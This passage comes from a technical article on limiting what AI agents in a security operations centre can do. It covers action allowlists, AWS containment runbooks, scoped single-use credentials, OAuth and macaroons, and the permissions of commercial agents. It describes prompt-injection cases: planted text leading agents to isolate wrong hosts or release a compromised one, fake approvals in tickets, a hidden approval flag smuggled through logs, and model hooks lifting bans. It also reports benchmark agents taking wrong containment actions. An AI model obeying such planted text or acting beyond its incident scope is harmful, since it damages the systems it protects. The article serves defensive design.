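Hammar and colleagues also prove that a suitable threshold keeps the chance of acting on a useless suggestion below any chosen limit. The proof assumes that new incidents resemble those used to set the threshold, which is least likely to hold for unforeseen incidents or ones in which an intruder has planted text. The score also compares only predicted times. If the model wrongly identifies BKP-01 as the compromised server, it may propose three ways of shutting off that server, predict two hours for each, and get a perfect score. The digital twin might not reveal the mistake, because it would show the effects of isolating BKP-01, not whether the server is compromised.

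Supporters of playbooks reply that an unforeseen attack seldom needs an unforeseen action. The SOC still isolates machines, disables accounts and blocks addresses, and a model that can only submit proposals can combine those actions in an order nobody planned. SOCpilot gives this some support, since all 1,147 of the analysts' tasks, from ten categories of incident, mapped to three of the five actions in its catalogue. But the mapping was coarse, because it counted 765 of the tasks as evidence collection, many on the basis of a single keyword. The study also included only cases whose tasks the SOC had recorded in a structured form.

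If the incident needs a new action, the response agent can draft a playbook for it as text. The playbook can't run until an analyst has reviewed it, tested it and added it to the catalogue. This delay matters more during an intrusion than afterwards. Fixed playbooks also work less well for recovery than for containment, because no short catalogue can cover every change an intruder might make to a server. Analysts can undo those changes with a model's advice once the server is offline and the intruder can no longer reach it.

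For incidents the SOC foresees, a small table in ordinary code could replace the response agent by sending every host with the verdict "compromised" to the isolation playbook, subject to the same checks. A response agent is more useful when an incident involves several hosts and accounts and the order of actions matters. For example, disabling m.osei first would warn the intruder while FIN-112 is still connected.

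## Which response actions should be permitted?

A fixed playbook does whatever its author wrote, so the policy check protects the company only if the allowlist leaves out playbooks that could do serious damage when run on a bad proposal. For example, AWS's ready-made playbooks, called runbooks, do jobs ranging from opening a helpdesk ticket to terminating a virtual machine, which can't then be restarted.

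### Four questions about each action

A SOC can build the list by asking four questions about every action that someone wants to add:

- What does it change? Isolating FIN-112 changes its network access and leaves its files and memory alone, so the evidence survives.
- Can somebody undo it? An analyst can release FIN-112 from the endpoint console, but nobody can bring back an email that the mail system has erased.
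- How far does it reach? Isolation affects one machine and the people who depend on it. Blocking an outside address at the firewall affects everyone in the company.
- Can code limit its arguments, meaning the values that the proposal fills in? Isolation needs one inventory number, which the policy check can compare with the incident record.

The answers depend on the target as well as the action. Isolating the accountant's workstation may keep one person from working for an afternoon, but isolating BKP-01 may make the company miss a night's backups, and releasing the server the next morning won't recreate them.

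| Action | Reach | Can the SOC undo it? | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | One machine and its users | Yes, by releasing it | Taking a server offline |
| Release a host | One machine, then whatever it can connect to | Only partly, since an intruder may already have moved on | Reconnecting the intruder |
| Revoke login sessions | One account | The user signs in again | Interrupting someone's work repeatedly |
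| Disable an account | One person, or every program that uses the account | Yes, by enabling it | Locking out an administrator during an attack |
| Reset a password | One account | No, but the user can get a new password | Sending the new password to a mailbox the intruder reads |
| Block an address | Usually the whole company | Yes, by removing the block | Cutting staff off from a supplier |
| Delete an email | One mailbox or many | Only if the system keeps a copy | Destroying evidence or a genuine warning |
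| Run a script | Whatever the script can reach | Depends on the script | Almost anything |

The intruder on FIN-112 most wants the host released, and a response agent that believed the story about an approved test might propose releasing it. Release looks harmless because it only reverses an earlier action. The SOC can let the agent isolate hosts, disable accounts and add blocks, and leave reversing those actions to analysts.

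Many systems send password reset links by email, and the intruder who controls m.osei may be reading the accountant's mail, so the playbook should have the accountant collect the new password from the helpdesk.

### "Isolate this host" and "run this script"

The incident record can allow FIN-112 as a target whether the proposal is to isolate it or to run a script on it. The playbook's author defined in advance what isolation does, but a script can delete files, copy them elsewhere, create an account or turn off the endpoint agent, and the policy check can't reliably predict what it will do.

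AWS's *Restricting access to root-level commands through SSM Agent* describes how much power a script tool gives on Systems Manager, the AWS service that Cado Security's product uses to run commands. The service relies on a small program on each server. That program has the highest permissions on the machine, so anyone allowed to send it commands has them too.

A tool that runs scripts can bypass the limits on the other permitted actions. Suppose the permitted actions include isolating a host, revoking sessions, disabling an account and running a script, and an incident covers the directory server. The policy check would refuse a proposal to disable the account r.lind, because the incident record doesn't name it. But the check would approve a script on the directory server, and that script could disable r.lind.

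Limiting the tool to tagged servers, as Cado Security's restricted version does, controls where a command runs but not what it does. Tools with less alarming names can be just as general, such as one that sends any request to the endpoint console or applies a configuration change written by the model. A practical test is that the model should write no part of what the machine will execute. A playbook that captures the memory of host 1187 with a fixed script passes, because the proposal supplies only the host number.

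The main argument for a script tool is that fixed playbooks handle clean-up after an intrusion less well than containment. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models plan this clean-up. It asked 23 models to examine disk copies of ten compromised cloud servers, find what the intruder had done and write a repair plan. Three models then graded the answers against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

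The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% across detection and planning. All the models did worse at planning than at detection, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 34.7 points. No model achieved complete detection and repair on any of the ten servers. The agents tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave out the rest. They also often missed persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder return later, and scored 58.8% on average for detecting them.

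The models only wrote plans, so the benchmark doesn't measure the effects of running them. But a partial clean-up could be worse than none, because the company might return a server to service while the intruder's backdoor still works. The SOC should therefore leave clean-up scripts off the list of permitted actions.

### Two AWS runbooks

AWS's containment runbooks are useful worked examples because they are reversible by design and the company documents their risks. The first contains an identity, which may be a user or a role (an identity that programs can take on). According to AWS, it works as follows:

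1. The runbook checks its inputs and makes sure that the storage area for saved settings isn't open to the public.
2. It saves the identity's current configuration there.
3. For an ordinary user, it disables the access keys, removes the password for the web console and attaches a policy that blocks older sessions. For a role, it attaches only the blocking policy, which stops sessions that began before containment.
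4. If someone later runs it in restore mode, it tries to put the saved configuration back.

The virtual-machine runbook leaves the machine running and cuts off its network. According to AWS, the runbook first saves the machine's security groups (the firewall rules attached to it). It then replaces them with a temporary group that allows all incoming traffic, and finally with a containment group that blocks all traffic except any that someone has specified.

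AWS's *Source containment* suggests a likely reason for the temporary group. Changing a machine's security groups doesn't end connections that AWS is already tracking, so an intruder could stay connected. AWS doesn't normally track connections while the rules allow all traffic, so switching to the temporary group first lets the final group cut them off. However, the machine briefly accepts more traffic than before, and a run that failed at that point would leave it more exposed.

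Both runbooks have a dry-run mode that reports what they would change. An analyst could read the report before approving the real run. Dry run is the default, so a request that omits the setting changes nothing. This is fail-safe, but the SOC could wrongly believe that it has contained the account. For the real run, the playbook should explicitly turn dry run off and then confirm that the identity or machine has lost its access.

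The SOC shouldn't put either runbook on the allowlist with all its arguments open. Containing and restoring are two values of the same argument, so permission to run the runbook would include permission to release the intruder. Other arguments are also risky:

- The exceptions to the network block could leave a path open to the intruder's own address.
- A list of identities controls who may read the saved configuration.
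- The tag argument adds a label to the machine during containment and removes it during restoration, so a free choice of tag could undermine any rule that relies on tags.
- The identity runbook has an option to reactivate disabled access keys on restoration, and AWS strongly recommends against reactivating a compromised key.

The playbook should define all of these settings in advance, and the proposal should supply only the target. An analyst who needs a different setting can run the runbook by hand.

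AWS rightly warns that the identity runbook needs elevated privileges, which could lead to privilege escalation or affect other systems. The runbook needs about 60 permissions, and AWS's example policy grants them over every resource in the account. They include creating access keys and attaching policies to users and roles, so anyone who held them directly could make themselves an administrator. Even a program that isolates a single machine needs broad powers. AWS's *Support Automation Workflow (SAW) Runbook*, a walk-through of the virtual-machine version, lists 45 permissions, 27 of which allow changes.

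The response agent therefore shouldn't hold the runbook's permissions. AWS lets the customer give the runbook its own role, and the playbook can start the runbook with fixed arguments. If nobody specifies a role, the runbook uses the caller's permissions, so the caller needs all 60 permissions.

AWS also warns that containment could interrupt other workloads and that restoration may fail and leave the identity or machine in an inconsistent state. The runbooks explain how to finish the job by hand. The saved configuration dates from the moment of containment, so it includes anything the intruder had already changed. If the intruder had added a permission to m.osei before containment, restoring the account would bring that permission back. An analyst should compare the saved settings with an older copy before restoring anything.

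AWS's *S3 Containment* describes a similar reversible runbook for cloud storage, which leaves the files in place and changes who can open them.

### Protected assets, rate limits and expiry

Even a model with a short list of reversible actions may use them on the wrong targets. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four models simulated intrusions that began with a phishing email and ended in an attempt to steal data. The models could read logs, alerts and emails, and could try to contain the attack by isolating a host, blocking a domain or resetting a user. Each model handled 40 incidents of up to 15 steps while a simulated attacker kept advancing.

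| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment action | First containment action (average step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

All four models correctly identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted on innocent targets too, taking about four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. Barnes fairly credits Sonnet with more restraint, but Sonnet still took a wrong action in 72% of the incidents where it acted, close to the other models' rates. The models had first looked at trusted evidence about the target in at most 54.2% of containment actions.

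Planted text caused some of the errors. Messages written to fit the incident got a model to use a planted name or address in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the model, while openly worded orders succeeded in 0% to 7%. The simulation is small and Barnes has no figures for human analysts, so it can't show whether people would do better. The simulator also didn't check targets against an incident scope. Even with that check, the SOC needs other limits for mistaken actions on targets within the scope.

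One of these is a list of protected assets, which the response side may not touch without a person's approval. The company in the example might include its backup, log and directory servers, the SOC's own machines, emergency administrator accounts, and the addresses of its bank and main suppliers. If BKP-01 got into an incident record, the policy check would still hold the proposal for an analyst to review.

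A protected-asset list only prohibits actions, so it should apply in addition to the incident scope, never in place of it. An intruder benefits from hiding on a protected machine because the SOC won't isolate it automatically. A proposed action against a protected asset should therefore alert an analyst at once.

The SOC could tag protected servers, and AWS can enforce a tag condition on a credential regardless of the policy check's result. But the virtual-machine runbook's role can create and delete tags. A SOC that relies on tags should remove that permission for the ones that mark protection, or keep the list of protected servers somewhere else.

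A rate limit caps how many targets an action may affect in a given period. The company might let the response agent isolate three hosts an hour per incident and ten an hour across all incidents, and require approval for more. The limit should count targets rather than requests, because a single request might name a group of 200 machines. The numbers should reflect how many wrong isolations the company thinks it could tolerate before somebody noticed.

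Rate limits work badly when an intrusion spreads fast. If ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment) reaches 60 machines in ten minutes, the agent would isolate three and wait. An analyst should be able to approve isolating the rest as one batch. An attacker could also use up the company-wide limit with decoy incidents before starting the real attack, so the SOC should reserve part of the limit for the most severe alerts.

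Expiry ends an action after a set time unless somebody extends it. It suits blocks on outside addresses, which affect everybody and tend to be forgotten. If an intruder tricks the agent into blocking a supplier, a block that lapses after a day limits the harm.

Automatic expiry is riskier for a compromised host, because an intruder can wait for the isolation to end. When the isolation period for FIN-112 ends, the system should ask an analyst to confirm or release the isolation, and escalate if nobody answers. For a machine that many people depend on, the SOC may prefer automatic release, as long as an analyst is warned first. AWS's documentation lists no expiry setting for either runbook, so the SOC would have to schedule the review or restoration itself.

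### Checking the action against a trusted record

A SOC could avoid much of this by removing every dangerous action from the list. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measures what is lost by doing this in network operations, which is similar to a SOC's work. In each scenario, an agent receives a task and a piece of operational text, such as a ticket, a log excerpt or a chat message, and picks one of six simulated tools. Four are low-risk, of which three only read information and one opens a ticket. Of the other two, one shows the layout of the internal network and one applies a configuration change.

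In 40 attack scenarios, the planted text contained open orders to ignore policy. In another 40, it contained subtler fake approvals, emergencies or vendor instructions. Running all 80 on three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) gave 240 attack instances. Ten more scenarios, each with a genuine, approved configuration change, gave 30 benign instances.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
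|---|---|---|
| None | 82.50% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 25.63% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety rules, repeated after the text | 21.67% | Not tested |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 18.33% | Not tested |
| Second call to the model as a judge | 10.00% | Not tested |
| Fixed allowlist | 5.00% | 0 of 30 |
| Check against change records | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The fixed allowlist left out the configuration tool, which stopped every attack that used the tool but also blocked every legitimate change. Similarly, a SOC allowlist without host isolation would protect BKP-01 but leave the intruder connected to FIN-112.

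The remaining 5.00% consists of 12 attacks in which planted text asked for the layout of the internal network. All three models requested it every time, and the allowlist let the requests through because it blocked only the tool that makes changes. The layout can help an intruder decide where to go next, so the SOC should also consider what an action reveals. A response agent with typed findings and an incident record should need few reading tools, and any it keeps should also be on the allowlist.

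The successful defence compares a proposed change with a record in the change-management system, where staff approve changes before making them. The code allows the change only if it has approval, the maintenance window is open, the record has an identifier, and the tool, device and configuration text match the record. A fake approval in a ticket has no effect because the code never reads the ticket. If a check fails, the code runs a safe action instead, such as fetching logs.

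None of the 240 attacks succeeded. The 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 1.58%, but the result follows largely from the design, since no attack scenario came with a valid record. Shayoni and colleagues also tested the code on ten valid records and 90 with faults such as an expired window or the wrong device, and it decided all 100 correctly. They describe the check on configuration changes in detail but explain little about how the code limits the network-layout tool.

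They also report that 99.17% of the final actions under attack were useful. This figure depends on the substitute actions, because the code blocked 82.50% of the models' proposals and fetching logs counted as useful. In a SOC, fetching more logs is a poor substitute for isolating a machine that is sending files to an intruder. The models were small and already dated, and each made a single decision, so the 82.50% failure rate for undefended models doesn't reliably indicate how often a current model would fail, though the record check depends much less on the model.

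Shayoni and colleagues assume that an attacker may know the checking code and write convincing approvals into tickets, but can't alter the change records. They acknowledge that the check can decide wrongly if a record is out of date, mistaken or tampered with.

This assumption is harder to satisfy in a SOC. Staff can approve a network change days ahead, down to the exact text, but an incident record doesn't exist until something has gone wrong. In the example, an alert created the record that names FIN-112 and m.osei. If any alert can create a record, an intruder might open an incident about BKP-01 by sending suspicious traffic from it, or faking traffic that appears to come from it, without editing a record. The SOC must therefore decide which kinds of alert may make a host eligible for automatic containment and which should only call an analyst.

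## How can credentials be limited to one incident?

A SOC can limit a credential to one incident by having a separate program create it when needed, for one action and one target from the incident record. The endpoint console or the directory then rejects it for anything else. Without this, the isolation playbook in the example holds a standing credential for all 4,000 hosts, and only the policy check stops it from isolating BKP-01. Policy checks can have faults, as Jing's gate did, but with a scoped credential the console can still reject a command that the check wrongly allows.

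### From the incident record to the credential

For the FIN-112 incident, the process has six steps:

1. The alert opens incident 2041, and its record lists host 1187 (FIN-112) and the account m.osei.
2. The response agent proposes isolating host 1187, and the policy check approves the proposal.
3. The policy check passes the proposal to the issuer, a separate program that only creates credentials. The issuer reads the incident record for itself and confirms that the incident is open and lists host 1187.
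4. The issuer creates and signs a credential for this one action and gives it to the playbook. Neither agent ever receives it.
5. The playbook sends the isolation command and the credential to the endpoint console. The console checks the signature and the expiry time, then compares the command with the credential and refuses any mismatch.
6. The console notes the credential's number so that nobody can use it again. If the playbook never uses it, it expires after a minute.

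The credential might look like this:

| Field | Value | What the field prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The SOC's credential issuer | Use of a credential that somebody else made |
| Intended system | Endpoint console | Use at the directory |
| Holder | Isolation playbook | Use by another program, if the console also checks who is calling |
| Action | Isolate host | Releasing the host or running a script |
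| Target | Host 1187 | Isolating BKP-01 |
| Incident | 2041 | Nothing, but it links the console's log to the incident |
| Expiry | 60 seconds after issue | Later use |
| Number | 70415, valid once | Repeated use |

Disabling the m.osei account takes a second credential, which works only at the directory. Someone who stole the first credential could at most isolate FIN-112, which the SOC was already about to do. The isolation continues after the credential expires, and releasing the machine takes a different credential, which the issuer gives only to analysts.

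The issuer can create a credential for any host, so the SOC has to guard it as closely as the administrator credential it replaces. The issuer should accept requests only from the policy check, and it should not contain a language model or read free text. OpenSSH's monitor is similarly restricted.

### AWS session policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already has most of these parts. A program that takes on a role there can attach a session policy, which adds limits for that session only. AWS explains that the session can take only the actions that both the role's policy and the session policy allow. The role can therefore serve as the action allowlist and the session policy as the incident scope. If the role permits isolating any of the company's cloud servers and the session policy covers only one server, the session can isolate only that server. Even a session policy that permits everything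 can't grant more than the role allows.

The session policy is optional, so a playbook that could take on the role directly could omit the policy and get the role's full permissions. Each role's trust policy lists who may take it on, and AWS gives an example that admits a single named role. The company should allow only the issuer to take on the role.

Session policies also have a size limit of 2,048 characters, according to AWS. A server's full identifier takes about 65 characters, so a policy can list roughly 25 to 30 servers. For a larger incident, the SOC can give the affected servers a tag such as "incident 2041" and write a policy that covers anything with that tag. As with the tags on protected servers, the response role must not be able to change this tag.

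Leaving an action out of the session policy doesn't always block it. AWS warns that, for some kinds of identity, a permission attached to the resource can still allow the request. The issuer should therefore explicitly deny whatever the session must never do.

### OAuth tokens

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used framework in which an authorization server gives a program an access token to present to another system. In the SOC design, the issuer is the authorization server and the endpoint console receives the token. Traditionally, a token's limits are a list of words called scopes, which are unrelated to the incident scope. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell point out in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that scopes can't express a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. Scopes can't express "isolate host 1187" either.

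RFC 9396 adds a structured object to OAuth authorization requests, with a type and optional fields for the actions, the system's location and the identifier of one resource. The authorization server must refuse a request with an unknown type, an unknown field, an invalid value or a missing required field, much as the policy check refuses a malformed proposal.

An object permits every action it lists on every machine it lists. Suppose an analyst wants to isolate FIN-112 and release FIN-118, another accountant's workstation, which turned out to be clean. An object that lists both actions and both machines would also permit releasing FIN-112. The issuer should write a separate object for each pair of action and machine, or preferably issue a separate credential for each.

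*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can trade one token for another, such as a narrower one. The request includes a subject token, which identifies the party on whose behalf the program is asking, and may include an actor token, which identifies who will act. If an analyst has approved the isolation, the new token can name the analyst as the subject and the playbook as the actor, and the console can log both. If the token named only the analyst, it would look in the log as if the analyst had isolated the machine by hand.

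One example token in Jones and colleagues lasts 60 seconds. Single use is optional, so the SOC has to build it in. Exchanging a token doesn't normally cancel the original, so a playbook that exchanged a broad token for a narrow one would still hold both. The broad token should stay with the issuer. The issuer should also verify which program is asking, because otherwise anyone who steals a token could exchange it for others.

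A token can also list the earlier parties in a chain of delegation, but the standard requires target systems to consider only the current actor when deciding on access. If the SOC wants to refuse requests that passed through a particular agent, the token issuer has to refuse them. In the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegation relationships across token types, and proposes one.

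### Credentials that the holder can only narrow

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. Each restriction is called a caveat, and a chain of signatures holds the caveats together. The signatures use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short value that nobody can compute without the key:

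s₀ = HMAC(root key, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "action = isolate")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "host = 1187")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time before 09:42")

The macaroon contains its identifier, its caveats and only the last signature, s₃. Its holder can add a fourth caveat by using s₃ as the key for the next step. To remove the caveat about the host, they would need s₁, and nobody can compute s₁ from s₃. The target system has the root key, so it recomputes the chain and accepts a request only if the last value matches and every caveat is true. Adding "host = BKP-01" doesn't give the holder access to that machine, because the target can't be both machines. Whoever added the caveats still has the less restricted macaroon they started from, so the issuer should never release that one.

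A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. The issuer could require the incident-record system to confirm that incident 2041 is still open, with each confirmation expiring within seconds. If an analyst closes the incident, an unused credential then stops working almost immediately. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of relying on saved results of permission checks, which is a good reason to add such a caveat to any credential that must last longer than a minute.

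Macaroons have two important drawbacks. They are bearer credentials, so anyone who obtains one can use it within its caveats. Only the service that created a macaroon can verify it, because verification needs the root key, which would also let its holder create new macaroons. Madden (2024) cites the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them, but also describes ways to combine them with OAuth. Most endpoint consoles won't accept macaroons, but a SOC could use them in its own gateway.

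### Hiding a credential and limiting it

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud services (SRE stands for site reliability engineering). It isn't a SOC product, but its documentation describes a deployed system that keeps credentials away from the model. Microsoft's *Security overview* explains that the model runs in one place, its tools run in a sandbox on a separate small virtual machine, and a third service, the identity sidecar, manages the credentials. A tool call goes as follows:

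1. The model chooses a tool, and the system starts a new process for it in the sandbox.
2. The identity sidecar issues a short-lived token for that call.
3. A network proxy attaches the token to the outgoing request, so the tool's own code never handles it.
4. The result goes back to the model without the token, and the process ends.

Planted text cannot make the model print credentials, because neither the model nor the sandbox stores any. Microsoft, assessing its own design, says it makes theft "structurally impossible". One weakness may remain, however. According to Microsoft's *Security Overview*, Python and terminal tools reuse one sandbox session throughout a conversation, and files persist between calls. A file that planted text created in one call could therefore affect the next call, which gets its own valid token.

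Hiding a credential doesn't stop an attacker from misusing it. If planted text persuades the model to restart the wrong service, the sidecar issues a valid token and the proxy attaches it. Only a limit on the token's permissions prevents that. For a SOC that can isolate hosts, the combinations are:

| | Credential works on every host | Credential isolates only host 1187, once |
|---|---|---|
| The model can read it | An attacker can steal it and isolate any host later | An attacker can steal it and isolate FIN-112 within the minute |
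| A separate service holds it | A misled agent can isolate any host | A misled agent can isolate FIN-112 |

Hiding the credential is still worthwhile, because a stolen broad credential keeps working after the SOC has shut down the agent. But a SOC that has to choose should limit the credential first.

The identity behind the Azure agent's per-call tokens has fairly broad permissions. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that customers grant access by resource group, a set of cloud resources managed together, and can't remove individual permissions, only whole groups. A token may work for only one call, but that call can affect anything in the group that the identity may change. Every agent, even one set to the read-only level, also gets a role that lets it acknowledge and close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription (the customer's larger administrative unit).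 A message that persuades a read-only agent that an alert is a false alarm could lead it to close the alert, even if no one has stolen a credential.

### When the target system offers only coarse permissions

Many systems can't accept a credential limited to one host. An endpoint console, for example, may offer only a single key that permits isolating every machine it manages. The SOC can put a gateway in front of the console, a small program that holds the broad key. The playbook presents its scoped credential to the gateway, which checks the credential and makes the one call it allows. This is McKerchar's sealed tool endpoint with an incident check added. The gateway can create and verify its own macaroons, so no other system needs to be able to check them.

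Draghia built something similar for Heimdall, an AI analyst that can run commands on a company's computers through the security company CrowdStrike's endpoint tool. A separate server holds the CrowdStrike key, and the agent has no copy. Before a command reaches that server, ordinary code classifies it as always allowed, needing approval or never allowed. It also deletes any permission flags the model has set. A person uses a fingerprint to approve one command on one host, and the request expires if nobody approves it in time.

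Draghia's published code has a weakness that a signed credential would avoid. It recognises an approved command by a hidden flag, which it looks for among the arguments that the model fills in. Draghia argues that the model doesn't know the flag exists, but an attacker who has read the article could plant the flag's name in a log. This attack might work unless other code removes unknown arguments first. An attacker who knows the format of a signed credential still can't create one without the key.

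A gateway has drawbacks. The console attributes every action to the gateway, so the SOC needs the gateway's logs to find out which incident an action belonged to. An intruder who took over the gateway would have the key to all 4,000 hosts. If the console supports groups of machines, the SOC can reduce that risk by giving the gateway a key that covers workstations but not servers. Similarly, an Azure customer can keep critical systems in a resource group that the agent can't access.

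### Who writes the incident scope?

These limits depend on the incident record being correct. If the investigation agent could add hosts to the record, planted text could cause it to add BKP-01, and the issuer would then create a valid credential for isolating that host.

Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an alternative in the OAuth standard, in which a program asks to read a medical record without knowing the record's number. The user picks the record while approving the request, and the returned token includes its number. The response agent could likewise ask to isolate a host and let the issuer fill in the host's number from the incident record. If the record lists several hosts, the agent has to choose one, but it can choose only from that list, which it didn't write.

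The list can come from detection rules, from the company's asset records or from people:

| Source | How an intruder could abuse it | What it can't establish | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rules | Trigger a rule against somebody else's host or account | Anything that no rule covers | Opening the incident with its first host and account |
| Asset records | Alter an entry or benefit from an outdated one | Whether a machine is compromised | Linking hosts to accounts and excluding protected assets |
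| People | Mislead them through the investigator's report | Anything that happens while nobody is watching | Unclear cases and protected assets |
| Language model | Plant text in the logs | Whether its own account is true | Suggesting additions for something else to confirm |

Detection rules run as ordinary code, so planted sentences can't change how they work, but some rules rely on fields that an intruder can write. If a rule counts failed logins and puts the targeted account into the incident record, the intruder can type r.lind fifty times, and the company may disable the account of its own head of IT, even with no language model involved. The rule should take identifiers only from events that another system has verified. The alert can safely name m.osei because the directory accepted the account's password. An endpoint agent's report about its own machine is also fairly safe, since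 an intruder who can fake it usually controls that machine already.

Asset records are less useful for starting an incident. They might show that the company assigned host 1187 to the accountant, which lets code add m.osei when an alert names only the workstation. If the company has since reassigned that workstation without updating the inventory, the wrong person loses access. Some inventories also automatically record whatever machines announce on the network, and a SOC shouldn't use those announcements to decide who owns a machine.

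An analyst can notice that an explanation makes no sense, or phone the accountant and ask where they are. But an analyst who sees only the investigator's summary can repeat its mistake. The screen for adding a host should therefore show the verified events and the asset record, so that "BKP-01, backup server, protected" appears beside the button.

The SOC also has to decide whose approval counts. *Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling*, a post from Permit.io, which sells authorisation software, gives an example policy for risky changes to live systems. The policy requires approval from an incident commander or the service owner, a sign-in with a second factor within the past 15 minutes, and a change ticket. Another rule blocks deletions and permission changes when nobody has declared an incident. These conditions are sensible for adding a host by hand. The post rightly separates the approval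 prompt from the rule that decides whether a person's approval is enough.

### Widening the scope as an intrusion spreads

Suppose that, while the SOC is investigating, the intruder signs in to FIN-118 as m.osei. The credential for FIN-112 doesn't work there, and nobody can extend it to cover FIN-118. The SOC has to add FIN-118 to the incident record before the issuer can create a new credential.

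Code can make some additions without an analyst. A reasonable rule might add a host when the directory has recorded a successful sign-in to it from an account already in the incident and its own endpoint agent has raised a separate alert. The sign-in alone shouldn't be enough, because the intruder could use m.osei to sign in to fifty machines and cause the company to isolate them all. Even when both conditions are met, the rule should never add a protected asset, and an analyst should take over after it adds a few hosts. The investigation agent can suggest FIN-118 and cite the records, but it can't add the host itself.

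*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes an OAuth extension that would make such requests easier to produce. When a target system refuses a program's request, its error message could specify exactly which authorisation is missing. If an endpoint console refused to isolate FIN-118, for example, the response agent could pass the console's description of the missing permission to the issuer. This is harmless as long as the issuer checks the request against the incident record like any other. If the issuer granted whatever the error message described, the console would set the credential's scope in response to the agent's own attempts.

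The issuer also needs its own code to check whether a request exceeds what the SOC has approved. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that no standard method exists, because each system gives the fields its own meaning, and permission to write may include permission to read. A SOC can simplify the comparison by defining separately named actions, none of which includes another, and checking whether each host number is on the list.

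According to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, any Azure SRE Agent user can allow a tool for one conversation, and the agent then uses it without asking for approval. Only an administrator can forbid a tool everywhere, and users can't override that. A SOC could likewise let analysts add hosts to one incident within limits that only an administrator can change.

However, the product lets administrators install hooks, which are scripts or language models that evaluate each tool call, and a hook's approval overrides even an administrator's ban. Microsoft logs every override. If the hook is a language model that reads the conversation, planted text might cause it to lift a ban that ordinary code would have enforced. A SOC should let hooks refuse actions but never approve ones that its fixed limits forbid.

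When the agent's own identity lacks a permission, it can also ask an administrator to let it act with theirs. Microsoft's *Security overview* says the agent doesn't cache these credentials after completion. *Agent Permissions* adds that in a "deep investigation" the agent stores the administrator's token and reuses it for every operation in that task. The administrator may approve the request to fix one fault, but planted text that the agent reads later in the same task could then make it use the token for something else. The Permit.io post recommends instead that a low-trust agent keep its own permission limit in live systems, even when the person who delegated the work could do more. In the example, an analyst who agrees to isolate FIN-118 should add that one host to the record and leave the issuer to create a credential for it, so that the analyst's own permissions never reach the agent.

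## What permissions do commercial products give their agents?

Most commercial SOC agents start with read permissions, and the customer has to enable containment. Few are strictly read-only, because many can close alerts or edit case records. They also differ in whose identity they use, which largely determines what an attacker gains by misleading them.

Six points matter for each product: whose identity the agent uses, what it can read, what it can change, what is enabled by default, who can widen its permissions, and whether investigation and response use separate credentials. The best public evidence is in vendors' permission tables and policy logs. Product pages and data sheets are marketing, but some state a default clearly enough to be useful.

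### Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent sorts alerts inside Defender, the company's suite of security products. It began as the Phishing Triage Agent, which examines emails that employees report as suspicious, and Microsoft has since extended it to some alerts about cloud services and user accounts. Microsoft says the email part is generally available and the cloud and account parts are in preview.

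An administrator must set up the agent, which then runs whenever a supported alert appears. It resolves alerts it decides are false alarms and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it decides the threat is real.

For email alerts the agent needs five permissions, and Microsoft gives a reason for each:

- Security Copilot (read) gives access to Microsoft's AI features for security.
- Security data basics (read) covers alerts and incidents.
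- Email & collaboration metadata (read) covers information about the reported emails.
- Email & collaboration content (read) covers the emails' text.
- Alerts (manage) lets the agent classify an alert and keep anything else from overriding its status.

The agent doesn't need the two email permissions for cloud and identity alerts. In every version, Alerts (manage) is the only permission that goes beyond reading. None of the permissions lets the agent isolate a host, disable an account or delete an email, so planted text can't make an agent with only these permissions do those things.

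An intruder's message could still lead the agent to close the alert for a real attack. Suppose the intruder uses m.osei's mailbox to send a colleague a fake invoice, and the colleague reports it. The agent then reads a message written entirely by the intruder. If the agent judges the invoice routine, it resolves the alert, and an analyst may never look at it. Microsoft's agent tags each incident and records its reasoning, so analysts can check closed alerts, but only if the SOC sets aside time.

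An administrator chooses the agent's identity during setup. Microsoft recommends creating a dedicated one in Entra, its directory service. The setup screen then offers only roles that contain the permissions the agent needs, or creates a new role with them. The administrator can instead connect an existing user account, and the agent then inherits all of that account's permissions. Connecting the account of a senior analyst who can isolate hosts, for example, would give the agent's identity that permission too. Microsoft advises against this and suggests a separate account with minimal permissions.

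A connected account also tends to have a long-lived credential. Microsoft recommends a distant expiry date because the agent stops working when its authentication lapses. The account can't use Microsoft's systems for temporary administrator rights and temporary passcodes, which don't support long-running background work. A dedicated identity avoids the problem of borrowed rights, but the agent still uses the same standing identity for every alert, rather than a credential that expires after one action.

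Only a Security Administrator can set up this agent, pause it or change its identity. For Security Copilot agents in general, Owners and Contributors can edit an agent's settings, including its identity, according to Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*. A SOC that runs several agents should therefore check the rule for each one.

Agents built by other companies get a weaker arrangement. Under their setup instructions, the customer assigns an existing user account, which Microsoft recommends against for its own agents. If such an agent uses data from a Microsoft product, a Global Administrator must first approve its permissions. This check is useful, but it happens only once and the agent keeps its access afterwards.

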